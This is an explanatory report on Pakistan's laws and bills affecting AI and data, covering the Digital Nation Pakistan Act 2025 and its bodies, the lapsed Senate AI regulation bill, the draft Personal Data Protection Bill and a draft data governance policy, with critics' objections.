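# Pakistan's laws and bills on AI, data and online content: the Digital Nation Pakistan Act 2025, the Senate AI bill, data protection and the cybercrime amendments

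## The Digital Nation Pakistan Act 2025 and the bodies it created

Pakistan has no law written for artificial intelligence (AI). The rules that affect AI are in an Act on digital government and in the cybercrime law. Parliament has not passed two bills, one on AI and one on personal data.

Parliament has two houses, the National Assembly and the Senate, and the four provinces have equal numbers of seats in the Senate. Ministers introduce government bills, and any other member may introduce a private member's bill. Each house normally refers a bill to a standing committee, a small group of members that examines the clauses and can recommend amendments. Once both houses have passed the same text, the president signs it (assent) and it becomes an Act.

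The federal Ministry of Information Technology and Telecommunication (the IT Ministry) handles digital policy. The National Database and Registration Authority (NADRA) issues national identity cards and keeps the citizen database.

The Digital Nation Pakistan Act, 2025 (the Digital Nation Act) is mainly about connecting the state's computer systems, and it contains the words "artificial intelligence" once.

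### From draft to statute

The federal cabinet approved a draft of the bill in principle on 11 June 2024, according to APP, the state news agency. Shaza Fatima Khawaja, then minister of state for IT, tabled the bill in the National Assembly on 16 December. Its plan for a digital identity for every citizen drew the most attention. According to Dawn's *Digital Nation Pakistan Bill tabled in National Assembly* (2024), the identity would include data on a person's health, assets and other social indicators, along the lines of schemes in the United Arab Emirates, India and Estonia.

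The assembly's IT committee wanted more time and deferred the bill on 18 December, according to the National Assembly of Pakistan's *Standing Committee on Information Technology & Telecommunication meets* (2024). It returned to the bill in January. The National Assembly of Pakistan's *Report of the Standing Committee on the Digital Nation Pakistan Bill, 2024* (2025) reproduces the bill before and after the committee's amendments. The original bill had a commission of 17 members and gave the heads of a new authority four-year terms, renewable once. The committee added the information minister to the commission, bringing it to 18 members, and gave the authority's heads a single five-year term instead. Journalists kept reporting the old figures for weeks. The numbers below come from the enacted text.

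The National Assembly passed the bill on 23 January 2025. On 27 January the Senate's IT committee approved it by four votes to two, Samaa TV reported, with Kamran Murtaza and Saifullah Niazi against. Murtaza was concerned about provincial autonomy. He wanted the new authority to have four members, one from each province, instead of two, according to Digital Rights Foundation's *Senate Committee on Information Technology and Telecommunication approves Digital Nation Pakistan Bill*. The committee voted his amendment down. Law Ministry officials told the senators that the subject was federal, so the provinces did not need to comment in writing.

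The full Senate passed the bill on 28 January, the same day as a contested amendment to the cybercrime law, according to the Pakistan Press Foundation's *Senate Passes PECA Amendment and Digital Nation Pakistan Bill Amid Protests*. The president signed the bill on 29 January, 44 days after Khawaja tabled it, and it took effect immediately.

### Three bodies, one prime minister

Most of the Act's 30 sections set up institutions. The text in the Gazette of Pakistan's *Digital Nation Pakistan Act, 2025* (2025) gives them this shape:

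| | National Digital Commission | Pakistan Digital Authority (PDA) | Oversight Committee |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Task | Sets digital policy, approves the National Digital Masterplan | Drafts the Masterplan and carries it out | Reviews the PDA's performance and finances |
| Members | 18: the prime minister (chair), four provincial chief ministers, seven federal ministers, the heads of five agencies including NADRA and the State Bank, and the PDA's chairperson as secretary | A chairperson and two members; the Commission can raise the number of members to five | Nine: the IT minister (convenor), three senior civil servants, an official of the Special Investment Facilitation Council, four people from the private sector |
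| Appointment and removal | Seats go with the office; the Commission can add members | The prime minister appoints, and can remove for recorded reasons | The prime minister appoints and removes the four private-sector members |
| Term | None | Five years, no extension | Three years for the private-sector members |
| Quorum | Three-fourths, including the prime minister | Two, including the chairperson | None set |
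| Meetings | At least every six months | Left to regulations | At least every quarter |

The National Digital Masterplan must contain a strategy, plans for sectors such as health, education and finance, a timetable with resources for each, and technical standards. The PDA must consult the provinces and the regulators while writing it, and must review it every year. Public bodies must then align their own policies and projects with it.

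The Commission needs three-fourths of its 18 members, rounded up to 14, to hold a meeting. The four provincial chief ministers therefore cannot block a meeting by staying away if the other 14 members all attend. They also cannot call one by themselves, because a quarter of the members, rounded up to five, must demand it. The prime minister can stop any meeting by not attending, because the assembly's committee removed the vice chairman who could have stood in.

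The prime minister's influence is just as clear in the other two bodies. *Digital Confusion Pakistan* (2025), a Dawn column by a barrister who teaches competition law at the University of Manchester, calls the PDA in effect "an extension of the prime minister" and the Oversight Committee something like a subset of the Commission. This is a fair reading of the membership lists, since the IT minister convenes the committee that reviews the PDA and also sits on the Commission that receives the review.

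### The clauses that reach AI

Section 8(g), the Act's AI clause, empowers the PDA to "carry out oversight, set standards, enforce compliance" in areas that the Commission assigns to it. The clause lists AI among these areas, along with data governance, virtual assets and other emerging technologies. The Act does not define AI. The better reading is that the PDA has no power over AI until the Commission assigns it, because the phrase "assigned by the Commission" would be redundant if the list itself assigned the areas.

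Even then, the PDA must not overlap with other regulators or contradict existing law. If a bank used an AI model to score borrowers, for example, the PDA would have to explain what its role was, since the State Bank already supervises the bank.

The original bill had the PDA "regulate" the assigned areas, but the assembly's committee replaced that verb with the present wording. It is hard to tell how much this reduced the PDA's power, since a body that sets standards and enforces compliance does most of what a regulator does.

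The PDA needs no assignment to act under section 8(h), which directs it to "develop and enforce" a National Data Strategy and a framework for data governance across the public and private sectors. Because AI systems rely on data, this clause could affect developers before 8(g) is activated, through rules on how they hold and share datasets. Custodians keep control of their own datasets. The Act's definition of the "data exchange layer", the system through which government bodies would share records, also exempts private companies from having to share proprietary data through it.

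Section 19 is harder to reconcile with that restraint. It lets the PDA seek information from "any person" on anything the PDA considers to concern its smooth functioning, regardless of other laws. A court might limit the section to public bodies, because the examples after "any person" are all organs of the state and the enforcement step refers to an "agency or entity". But the drafters also wrote "including but not limited to", which supports a broader reading.

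Section 28 makes the Act prevail over conflicting laws, except those with specific measures on citizens' data rights and cybersecurity. The exception would matter a great deal if Pakistan had a data protection law, but it has none.

The same gap affects digital identity. Section 2(i) defines it as a secure, verifiable credential that NADRA issues and manages under its 2000 ordinance. The definition does not mention the health and asset records described in the press accounts. There is also no rule on which records an agency may link to the credential, who may look at them, or how long anyone may keep them.

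Section 23 protects members and staff of all three bodies from lawsuits and prosecution for acts done in good faith. Anyone alleging bad faith, fraud or gross negligence must prove it beyond reasonable doubt, the standard used in criminal trials. Section 29 bars courts and tribunals from hearing challenges to decisions made under the Act or suspending those decisions by injunction. An ordinary statute cannot take away the High Courts' constitutional powers, so a court might still hear a petition claiming that the PDA had acted outside its powers, but the petitioner would have to win that argument before the court considered any other.

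### A ministry ignores an AI standard

Suppose the PDA wants every ministry to test an AI system for errors before using it to decide who receives a welfare payment, and one ministry goes on using an untested system. The steps would be these:

1. The Commission meets, with at least 14 members and the prime minister present, and assigns AI to the PDA. Alternatively, the PDA writes the rule into the technical standards of the Masterplan, which the Commission also has to approve.
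2. The PDA issues the standard. The enforcement procedure in section 12 covers breaches of the Masterplan and of PDA directives, with no reference to a free-standing standard. A careful PDA would back the standard with a directive, and for that section 8(b) requires the Commission's approval.
3. The PDA asks the ministry what system it is using. If no answer comes, the Commission can order one within ten working days.
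4. The PDA sends a formal notice with the failing, the correction it wants and a deadline.
5. If the ministry still does nothing, the PDA reports it to the Commission. The Commission can take whatever remedial action it thinks necessary, or it can grant the ministry an exception.

The PDA cannot itself switch the system off or discipline an official. The final decision belongs to the Commission, which the prime minister chairs. The interior and finance ministers also sit on it, even when the offender is their own ministry. The Act has conflict-of-interest rules for the PDA and the Oversight Committee but none for the Commission. Enforcement therefore depends on the prime minister, who can ignore the report or have the standard obeyed, and could probably have enforced it without the Act. The person who lost the welfare payment has no role in the process, because the Act gives the public no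 way to complain.

Much of this procedure does not cover private companies, because the notice and referral in section 12(4) apply only to a "public entity". Section 12(1) is wider. It obliges all "entities identified in the Masterplan" to align with it, so a Masterplan could in principle name private firms. The PDA may recommend "sanctions" to the Commission, but it is unclear which ones, since the Act creates no offence, contains no schedule of fines and sets up no licence that the PDA could withdraw. The PDA's regulations must be consistent with the Act, and a fine based on a regulation alone would have a weak legal basis.

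Only indirect pressure remains. Ministries could stop buying from a firm that ignored the standard. The Commission could direct the State Bank or the telecoms regulator to align its policies with the Masterplan, and those bodies could then use their powers under their own laws. The PDA could also demand information under section 19 and report a refusal. A firm that wanted to challenge any of this as unlawful would first have to overcome section 29.

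### What has happened since January 2025

The PDA had no members for almost seven months. Dawn reported that notifications dated 19 August 2025 appointed Sohail Munir as chairperson and Muhammad J. Sear as a member. Munir had been advising the Abu Dhabi government and Sear ran a startup in the United Arab Emirates, according to BOL News' *Federal Government launches Pakistan Digital Authority, Begins work under Digital Nation Bill*. Both have five-year contracts that run "until further orders", a phrase Business Recorder's *Dr Sohail made PDA chairperson* (2025) quotes from the notifications. That wording is consistent with the prime minister's power to remove them. The third seat was vacant at the time. Two people make a quorum and the chairperson has a casting vote, so the chairperson controls the PDA's decisions for as long as that seat stays vacant.

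The Masterplan has moved slowly. In January 2026 PDA officials said they had started to finalise it in consultation with all four provinces, according to ProPakistani's *PDA to Accelerate Pakistan's Digitization With New Master Plan* (2026). In March Khawaja, by then a full federal minister, told the National Assembly that the PDA would prepare the plan and the Commission would approve it, as APP's *Pakistan strengthens digital transformation & cybersecurity framework* reported. In May the economic affairs minister, Ahad Cheema, hoped that the provinces would finish their comments before the federal budget, according to the Press Information Department's press release *Government Aims to Complete Provincial Consultations on NDMP Before Budget* (2026). Radio Pakistan's *Govt advancing national digital master plan* (2026) reported that on 28 September Cheema described the government as "advancing"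 the plan, but it does not mention approval.

The government has started collecting data without waiting for the plan. On 8 October Prime Minister Shehbaz Sharif told all federal ministries to digitise their records on schedule and supply them to a central data centre. The Express Tribune's *PM orders ministries to push digitisation* (2026) reports that he also praised the Health Ministry's work towards universal medical records. Neither that article nor Radio Pakistan's *PM emphasizes timely digitization of relevant govt data* (2026) describes the occasion as a meeting of the Commission.

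As of early December 2026, there are no known reports of a formal Commission meeting, an approved Masterplan or a decision assigning AI to the PDA. Any of these could have happened without publicity, but the Act requires the Commission to meet at least every six months, so it should have met three times by now, and a meeting of the prime minister and four chief ministers usually makes the news. Radio Pakistan's *Govt implementing national AI ecosystem, Senate informed* (2026) reports that a minister described the government's AI programmes to the Senate on 27 October, including a planned $1 billion of investment by 2030, but it does not list the PDA among them. Most likely nobody has yet used section 8(g) for AI.

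### The government's case and its critics

Ministers defend the Act as a solution to fragmentation. In the statement of objects attached to the bill, Khawaja promised to eliminate redundant digital projects across federal, provincial and local government and to speed up growth through better public services. A Press Information Department release listed the benefits as official documents on a mobile phone, no queues and less trouble for businesses. Khawaja told the assembly in March that electronic filing had cut the time for processing a file from 25 days to about four, and Sharif credited data sharing between institutions with the success of a fuel subsidy scheme. These are good arguments for digitisation but weaker ones for this structure, since both gains came without any Masterplan that the Commission is known to have approved.

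The opposition's main charge was surveillance. Omar Ayub Khan, then leader of the opposition, called the bill a means of tracking citizens, according to Hamza in *Pakistan approves Digital Nation Bill despite resistance from Khan's party*. Khawaja had already told the assembly's committee that the draft contained no provision for data surveillance, and later described the aim as "empowering citizens, not monitoring them". Khawaja is right about the wording, since the Act gives nobody the power to intercept or monitor communications. Ayub's worry has more to do with what becomes possible once health, tax and identity records can be linked. Nothing in the Act stops an agency from using a record for purposes other than the one it was collected for.

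Murtaza raised the issue of the provinces again in the full Senate and accused the government of centralising authority in Islamabad, while other opposition members complained of too little consultation, as Digital Rights Foundation's *Senate passes PECA Amendments and Digital Nation Pakistan Bill 2025* reported. Khawaja had listed consultations with the telecom and banking associations, NADRA, the telecoms regulator and the State Bank, but the list included no civil-society group or province. The Law Ministry thought the bill did not need written comments from the provinces, and the government then had to spend at least the first five months of 2026 seeking their comments on the Masterplan.

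The Digital Rights Foundation was sceptical that the Oversight Committee, which the IT minister heads, would be impartial, and put that word in quotation marks when describing it. It also reported that Palwasha Khan, who chaired the Senate committee, was uneasy that the bill had gone ahead of a data protection law.

Amnesty International, the human rights organisation, went furthest. Its regional campaigns deputy Babu Ram Pant complained that the bill failed to "incorporate any human rights safeguards", in Amnesty International's *Pakistan* (2025). That is slightly too strong, given the exception for data-rights laws in section 28, though an exception for laws that Parliament has not passed protects very little. On 7 February 2025, nine days after assent, Amnesty International (2025) wrote to Khawaja with a list of amendments. It asked for:

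- data protection and human rights impact assessments before any digital identity system goes live;
- a guarantee that people can still get essential services by non-digital means;
- the standard principles of data protection in the Act itself, among them limits on the purposes for which agencies use data and on how long they keep it;
- yearly reporting by the PDA on the Act's effects on rights and inequality;
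- a role for Parliament in vetting the members of all three bodies;
- the repeal of sections 23 and 29.

The purpose limit addresses Ayub's fear more directly than anything the opposition is reported to have proposed. Repealing section 29 would most help people harmed by automated decisions, because a court could then examine what the PDA had or had not done. The PDA already has to publish an annual report and submit to the Auditor-General's audit, which the government could cite in reply. Both are useful checks on money and progress, but neither gives an individual a remedy.

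The government did not follow the letter's proposal on vetting. Six months after the letter, the prime minister filled two of the PDA's three seats by notification, following a search by a committee that Khawaja led. According to Dawn, the committee's other members were all ministers or senior civil servants.

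## The Senate bill to regulate artificial intelligence

While the government was preparing the Digital Nation Act, Senator Afnan Ullah Khan of the prime minister's party, the Pakistan Muslim League-N, proposed a separate law for AI. His private member's bill, the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2024 (the AI Bill), would have created an AI regulator with the power to fine violators billions of rupees. The Senate's IT committee had the bill for at least most of a year and never decided on it.

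### A commission, a fund and very large fines

The bill would have created a National Artificial Intelligence Commission in Islamabad as the regulator, unconnected to the National Digital Commission. It would have had a chairperson and four members on MP-1 pay, a senior federal grade, according to ProPakistani's *Senate Panel to Deliberate on Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2024* (2024). The federal government would have appointed them and covered their running costs from a dedicated AI regulation fund. The bill would have barred members from holding any other public or political office.

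The News' *Senate bill seeks to regulate AI, proposes billion-rupee fines* lists the AI Commission's main tasks:

- ensuring equal access to AI opportunities for all citizens, whatever their religion, gender, ethnicity, location, wealth or physical ability;
- keeping humans in control of AI, particularly in national security, health and education;
- guaranteeing that AI systems are safe, secure from "malicious use" and free from errors;
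- building up AI research and development;
- using AI to improve public services.

The bill also covered users' privacy, openness about how AI systems collect and use data, telecommunications, cybersecurity and environmentally sustainable economic practices. This is too much work for five people, and some of the duties conflict, because a body that promotes AI in hospitals and banks has a reason to be lenient with the systems it has promoted. The task of guaranteeing error-free systems is impossible, because every AI system makes errors.

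Anyone could have paid a fee to complain to the AI Commission about a violation. If the commission confirmed the violation, it would have started proceedings against the offender. Appeals would have gone to the High Court or to a tribunal set up by the federal government. In this respect the bill was better than the Digital Nation Act, which has no complaints procedure.

The fines ranged from Rs1.5 billion to Rs2.5 billion, or about $5.4 million to $9 million at the exchange rate of September 2024, and could go higher in cases involving the "dissemination of sensitive or classified data". But The News found that the bill did not specify which violations would lead to a fine. This was the bill's worst fault, because the tasks listed above are instructions to a regulator, and a company could not work out from them what it had to do or avoid.

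Under the bill, a woman who suspected that her bank's AI model refused loans to women more often than to men could have paid the fee and complained. But the equality task, as reported, concerns access to AI opportunities, not fair treatment by an AI system, and the areas singled out for human control do not include banking. The AI Commission would have had to decide for itself whether the bank had violated anything. If it decided to fine the bank, the reported range started at Rs1.5 billion, whether the bank was a small lender or the largest in the country. The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, ties its fines to listed breaches and sets maximums.

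### The bill's path through the Senate

Khan gave notice of the bill on 9 August 2024 and introduced it on 9 September, according to the Senate of Pakistan's *The Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2024*. Some press reports give 9 August as the date of introduction.

In a very short speech in Urdu, Senator Khan told the Senate that AI had a growing role in daily life and that humans rather than machines should make the critical decisions. The bill's purpose was to "monitor and regulate" such things, according to the official report of the debate (Senate of Pakistan, 2024). The bill's written statement of objectives called for more human involvement to prevent "an unseen catastrophe", and for closer supervision of the spread of data and information at home and abroad.

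Khawaja did not oppose introducing the bill. She pointed out that the government already had an AI policy committee and an AI taskforce, and asked the Senate's committee to call them in. Khan welcomed the idea. The Senate of Pakistan's *Daily Journal* (2024) records that the Senate gave leave to introduce the bill and that it went to committee.

The committee postponed a meeting on the AI Bill in early October. When the committee took up the bill in November, the IT Ministry advised that it might be premature to set up an AI regulator. The committee agreed to consult further and then go through the bill clause by clause, and expected a final version by 31 December, according to The News. There are no known reports that it produced one.

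In 2025 the ministry put its opposition to the bill in writing. It argued that more than 50 countries had a national AI policy or strategy, while fewer than 10 had AI laws. According to official documents that Business Recorder described, the ministry said Pakistan first needed to sort out data governance, data availability and data protection. CW Pakistan's *Pakistan to Prioritize AI Ecosystem and National Policy Before Implementing AI Regulation* (2025) reported that the committee heard the same argument in May.

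The ministry's objection to this bill was reasonable, since a regulator with no defined offences to enforce could have done a lot of damage to a young industry. The objection is weaker as a general argument for waiting to regulate AI. The ministry wanted an AI "ecosystem" first but didn't say how to judge when one existed, so it could repeat the objection indefinitely. The ministry was also responsible for drafting the missing data protection law.

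The committee discussed the bill again on 31 July 2025. Members stressed that regulating AI was urgent, according to Hashmi (2025) in *Senate IT Committee Reviews AI Regulation, Crackdown On Illegal Call Centers*. They also discussed a Rs16 billion budget for AI and other technologies, a Pakistani language model, chip design, telecom services and police raids on 54 call centres. Neither Hashmi nor Profit's *Senate panel pushes inclusive agenda for AI and emerging tech growth* reports a vote on the bill.

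Some press reports in July and August 2025 wrongly said that the cabinet had approved the AI Bill. Reporters had almost certainly confused it with the National AI Policy, a plan from the Ministry of Information Technology and Telecommunication that includes a National AI Fund, centres of excellence and ethical objectives. Cabinet approval would not have made the bill law, since it was still before a Senate committee.

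### Disposal without a vote

According to the Senate's entry for the bill, the committee neither passed nor rejected it, so it "stands withdrawn from the Committee". The entry cites the proviso to Standing Order 2.53A(iii) as the basis for this. Standing orders are written orders of the Senate's chairman, under the Senate of Pakistan's *Rules of Procedure and Conduct of Business in the Senate 2012* (2012). Judging by the entry, the proviso disposes of bills that a committee has failed to decide on.

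The AI Bill officially ended because the committee did not reach a decision, and its entry in *Private Member Bills*, the Senate of Pakistan's running list, does not attribute this to Khan. The word "withdrawn" is therefore misleading, because it suggests that he gave up on the bill. The list normally makes it clear when movers withdraw a bill themselves. For example, it records that the Social Media (Age-Restricted Users) Bill ended on 18 August 2025 when its two movers withdrew it in the house, four weeks after introducing it. The Senate has a separate order, 2.23, for movers who miss three committee meetings in a row, which it used against a medical council bill.

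The Senate's list, in a version with entries up to June 2026, shows the bill as disposed of but gives no date. The committee last discussed the bill, as far as is known, on 31 July 2025, so the disposal came within about a year of that date. The column for a committee report is empty, and the full Senate never voted on the bill's contents.

Most private members' bills fail to become law. Of the 65 on the list with notice dates from 9 August 2024 to April 2026, including the AI Bill, five had become Acts. Senators from several parties moved one of the five, a bill restricting public assemblies, and the Senate passed it on 5 September 2024, three days after its introduction and four days before Khan introduced the AI Bill. A committee can work very quickly when enough parties want a bill, but the AI Bill had only one mover and the ministry was reluctant.

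### What the critics wanted

Nighat Dad, founder of the Digital Rights Foundation, called the bill "odd" and "abstract" in comments to The News. Her first objection was that it promised to protect privacy in a country without a privacy law. Under the reported provisions, the AI Commission was to protect users' privacy and make data collection transparent, but Pakistan had no general law on when companies may collect personal data or what they may do with it. Dad and the IT Ministry agreed on this point, and Amnesty International also asked for a data protection law.

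Dad also objected that the bill was mostly about setting up a commission and contained little on AI itself. This is fair, though a regulator can write detailed rules later if the statute gives it clear powers and limits. The AI Bill put few limits on the government's control of the regulator. Amnesty International noted in a February 2025 letter that the government could add members to the AI Commission, set their qualifications, change how it appointed them and issue policy directives on AI. If a ministry used facial recognition, the commission would have had to investigate the same government that appointed and funded it. The ban on members holding other offices would have helped a little, as would the yearly audit by the Auditor-General, which Amnesty welcomed. Amnesty also wanted Parliament to vet the members and a clear rule that even unpaid ties to AI companies were a conflict of interest.

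The letter also objected to a clause that risked barring people with disabilities from membership. The clause is hard to reconcile with the bill's promise of equal access regardless of physical ability.

Amnesty's larger complaint was about what the bill left out. The bill had no list of banned uses, and Amnesty wanted it to prohibit public facial recognition, social scoring, predictive policing and emotion recognition, among others. The bill also didn't require anyone to assess how an AI system would affect people's rights before using it, or to enter the system in a public register. Amnesty also asked for a free complaints process, a right to an explanation of AI-assisted decisions, and a right for public interest groups to bring cases themselves.

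These proposals would have fixed much of the problem with the fines, because a company can check whether it has used a banned system or failed to publish an assessment. They would also have helped the woman who was refused a loan, because she could have asked the bank for an explanation before paying to file a complaint. But they would have needed much more money and staff than a five-member commission would probably have had.

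Amnesty sent the letter to Khawaja and called the bill "Pakistan's forthcoming AI Act", which overstated its prospects. Under the Senate's rules, the member who introduces a private member's bill is in charge of it, unless they authorise another member to take charge. Khawaja was not in charge of the AI Bill, and her ministry had already advised against its central proposal.

Asad Baig, director of the Pakistani media group Media Matters for Democracy, pointed out that the bill did not specifically deal with deepfakes, meaning audio, images or video that AI has made or altered so that a real person seems to say or do something they did not. It also did not deal with possible remedies, such as watermarks on AI-generated content. The closest reported provision, on "malicious use", is too vague to settle who must label what. This gap matters less now because, according to the law firm Morrison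 Foerster, the 2025 cybercrime offences apply to AI-generated content without naming AI.

Baig thought Pakistan did not yet need any law to regulate or promote AI. He preferred AI-friendly policies in each sector and more money for university research. Amnesty, by contrast, wanted a binding law much stricter than the one Khan had drafted.

Mubariz Siddiqui, founder of the firm Carbon Law, also considered the bill poorly thought out, and warned that a serious law would have to deal with misuse without stifling innovation. The bill's support for research partly addressed this concern, but its fines did not, because a start-up cannot plan around a penalty of at least $5.4 million for an unspecified violation.

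The digital rights researcher Shmyla Khan (2025) argued in *Superficial regulation* that most plans to regulate AI in Pakistan are really plans to control content, and she welcomed the caution over the AI Bill in committee. The bill partly fits that description. Its stated aims included supervising the spread of information, and the only type of case that press accounts link to a heavier fine is the spread of sensitive data. But its provisions on human control in health and education have nothing to do with censorship.

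The senator is not known to have replied to any of these critics. Khan's remark about critical decisions is the best argument for some law, and it applies to systems already in use. Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government lists facial recognition among the AI tools in Pakistan's criminal justice system and predictive analytics among their uses. It found no dedicated law on AI in criminal proceedings, only the National AI Policy and judicial guidelines of April 2026, neither of which deals specifically with criminal justice.

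### No successor so far

As of early December 2026, there are no known reports of another private member's bill in the Senate on AI or deepfakes. Neither term appears in the later titles on the Senate's list, which runs to June 2026. On 24 August senators introduced bills on acid attacks, the abuse of domestic workers and other subjects, but none on AI, according to the Senate of Pakistan (2026). However, a bill amending the Penal Code could include a clause on deepfakes without the word appearing in its title.

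In January 2026, Senator Khan also introduced a bill to regulate virtual assets such as cryptocurrencies. It was still in committee when the Senate updated its list of bills.

The government has not adopted the proposal for an AI Commission. Since January 2025 it has been able to assign responsibility for AI to the PDA instead. In the Senate on 27 October 2026, ministers spoke of "responsible AI governance" and of Pakistan's membership of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a new China-led body. Radio Pakistan's account of the session mentions no plan for an AI law.

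## The Personal Data Protection Bill and the rules that stand in for it

The IT Ministry, Nighat Dad and Amnesty International disagreed about the AI Bill, but all thought Pakistan needed a data protection law. The ministry has been drafting one since 2018. The Personal Data Protection Bill (the Data Protection Bill) matters for AI because much of the data that AI systems use is about people, though the bill would not regulate AI as such. It would set rules on when a company or ministry may collect personal data, and whether it may reuse the data to train or run an AI system or send it abroad. It would also restrict decisions that a computer makes about a person without human involvement.

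As of early December 2026, there are no known reports that Parliament has passed the bill. *Pakistan can no longer wait for personal data protection law* (Saifullah Khan, 2026) confirmed in August that the bill was still a draft.

### Eight years of drafts

The federal cabinet approved a version of the bill in February 2022, according to Digital Rights Monitor's *Federal cabinet approves Cloud First Policy, Personal Data Protection Bill* (2022). On 19 May 2023 the ministry published another version, which Biometric Update's *Pakistan data protection bill approaches vote and draws criticism from Privacy International* reported as "final". Ten days earlier, supporters of the former prime minister Imran Khan had attacked military buildings. ProPakistani reported that the cabinet wanted more on national security in the bill because of the attacks, but the ministry told a Senate committee that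 it was still waiting for the cabinet to specify what it wanted.

The cabinet approved the 2023 bill in late July. A statement carried by Digital Rights Monitor urged the National Assembly to send the bill to a standing committee for open debate. The assembly had little time to do so, because the president dissolved it on 9 August.

The ministry later took comments on the bill again. According to CW Pakistan, it expected to finish a revised draft within two weeks and then send it to an inter-ministerial committee and to the cabinet for approval in principle. This returned the bill to an earlier stage, since the cabinet had already approved it twice. The ministry was "refining key provisions", but no known report names a provision it changed. In July 2026 the Digital Rights Foundation (2026) still listed the scope of consent, the rules on transfers abroad and the regulator's independence as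 unresolved. The Express Tribune's *Cybersecurity key to achieving Digital Pakistan vision* (2026) reports that Khawaja discussed encryption and security standards when she spoke about digital trust at a cybersecurity conference in November, but it does not mention the bill.

### What the 2023 draft would do

The draft broadly follows the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Organisations could collect only the data they needed for a specific and legitimate purpose, and could not reuse it in ways incompatible with that purpose. They would have to register with a new regulator, the National Commission for Personal Data Protection (the data commission), or notify it if they were already registered with another public body. These details come from Chambers' *Data Protection & Privacy 2026* (2026), a legal guide whose Pakistan chapter is by a law firm that has helped the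 government draft legislation.

People could see their data, correct it, have it erased or receive a copy to take elsewhere. They could withdraw consent at any time. After a data breach, the organisation would normally have 72 hours to tell the data commission and the people affected.

The clause on automated decisions matters most for AI. Chambers describes it in one place as a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing", and in another as covering automated decision-making, including profiling, that presents significant harm. If harm is a condition, a bank could argue that refusing a small loan does not cause significant harm. The word "solely" is also a weakness, because the bank could have an employee approve whatever the AI model recommends.

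Developers would also have a large exception for training data. The draft does not count data as personal if it is anonymised, or if it is pseudonymised (for example, by replacing names with codes) and cannot identify anyone. Digital Rights Foundation's *Personal Data Protection Bill Summary Table*, which quotes the draft clause by clause, objects that combining several anonymous datasets can reveal who the people are. The risk is real, but treating all anonymised data as personal, as the foundation proposes, would make ordinary medical statistics much harder to publish. A better solution would be to test how easily someone could re-identify the data.

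Under the draft bill, sensitive data includes health, financial, biometric and genetic data, identity cards, religious beliefs, political affiliations and ethnicity. An organisation would generally need explicit consent to use it. The draft also lists conditions such as medical purposes, legal proceedings and "functions conferred by law". Chambers presents these as additional to consent, but one applies where nobody can reasonably obtain consent, so at least some must be alternatives to it.

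The definition of critical data in section 2(g) covers non-public data that a "public service provider" retains, data that sector regulators identify and the data commission classifies as critical, and data related to international obligations. It is unclear whether all the data a public hospital holds on its patients would be critical, or only the data the commission classified that way.

The scope of "critical data" matters because section 31 requires organisations to process it on servers inside Pakistan, a rule known as data localisation. If the term is read broadly, a public hospital could not send a patient's notes to an AI model running abroad. Other personal data could go to countries with adequate protection. For transfers to other countries, the data commission could give permission based on a contract, explicit consent or an international obligation. The commission would also have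 to devise a way to keep some sensitive data in Pakistan.

The federal government would set up the regulator, the data commission, within six months of the law taking effect. Section 35 calls it "an autonomous body under the administrative control of the Federal Government", which is nearly a contradiction. The government could add members and decide their qualifications and how to appoint them. It could also issue binding policy directives to the data commission, and would write the rules under the law. The AI Bill gave the government much the same control over the AI Commission.

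**Fines.** The draft sets its fines in US dollars:

| Violation | Maximum fine |
| --- | --- |
| Unlawful processing or disclosure | $125,000, or $250,000 for a repeat |
| The same, with sensitive data | $500,000 |
| The same, with critical data | $1 million, or what the data commission deems appropriate |
| Inadequate security | $50,000 |
| Continuing after someone withdraws consent | $50,000 |
| Failing to answer the data commission's notice, satisfy it or correct the violation | $2 million |
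| Fine on a "legal person", such as a company | 1% of annual gross revenue in Pakistan or $200,000, whichever is higher |

The best-known number in the bill became its $2 million maximum. CW Pakistan's *Pakistan Takes Stride Towards Digital Privacy* (2023) gives it as the maximum for violations in general, and Chambers ties it to unlawful processing. The clause itself covers organisations that fail to deal with a notice from the data commission. The rule on legal persons applies "notwithstanding" the clauses before it, so it might replace the $2 million maximum for companies. If it does, a company earning $20 million a year in Pakistan would face at most $200,000, unless the data commission used its power to assess another amount.

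### Objections to the draft

Privacy International, a London-based campaign group, complained of "vague exceptions allowing the government to evade responsibility" and deny people access to their data. It said the draft did not define "national security" and defined "public interest" and "legitimate interest" too broadly. This matters because under Section 32 the data commission would have to devise a mechanism for sharing sensitive data with the government where public order or national security is involved, and organisations would have to hand over copies by a deadline. The section requires the request to be within existing law, but the bill is supposed to improve on Pakistan's existing laws.

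The Digital Rights Foundation wanted precise definitions of these terms, published conditions for transfers, and clear criteria and examples for critical data. Both groups said the regulator would not be independent enough. This is their most serious objection, because the government holds some of the largest databases in the country. Saifullah Khan notes that a government inquiry reportedly found that the details of 2.7 million citizens in NADRA's database were compromised between 2019 and 2023. The data commission would have had to investigate breaches like this one.

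Privacy International called data localisation part of a "worrying trend". Technology companies would bear much of the cost, since those serving Pakistan from abroad would need local servers for any critical data they handled. The Digital Rights Foundation doubted that Pakistan had enough data centres, or reliable enough electricity, to meet a similar requirement in a newer government policy. It warned that poorly run local servers could be less secure than a foreign cloud, and proposed allowing foreign storage for now if the data was encrypted and the keys stayed in Pakistan.

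Saifullah Khan makes a commercial case for passing a data protection law. Foreign banks and hospitals often cannot send personal data to a country without adequate protection, and Pakistan wants to raise its IT exports from about $4.5 billion to $25 billion within five years. This is a good argument for the bill's general protections, but not for localisation, which restricts the transfer of Pakistani data abroad.

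The ministry is not known to have published an answer to any of these objections. It has said only that it wants a "balanced framework" that suits industry and meets global standards.

### A policy in place of a law

On 30 June 2026, Profit's *Govt seeks feedback on draft Data Governance Policy 2026* reported that the ministry had opened a draft National Data Governance Policy for comment until 10 July. Khawaja was still holding consultations on the draft on 5 August, according to APP's *Shaza chairs high-level consultation on National Data Governance Policy 2026*. There are no known reports that the government has adopted the policy.

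The policy would bind federal public bodies but not private companies in general. It would only encourage the provinces to adopt it, although they hold land records and much other data that the federal government wants to connect.

On AI, the draft policy is better than the Data Protection Bill. It proposes a public-sector registry of automated decision systems and a right to "meaningful human review" of automated decisions, which means an official could not just approve results unread. Citizens could find out who in government had looked at their data, when and why. But the policy would also let the government use citizens' data to train AI models, and the Digital Rights Foundation wanted people to be able to refuse without losing public services.

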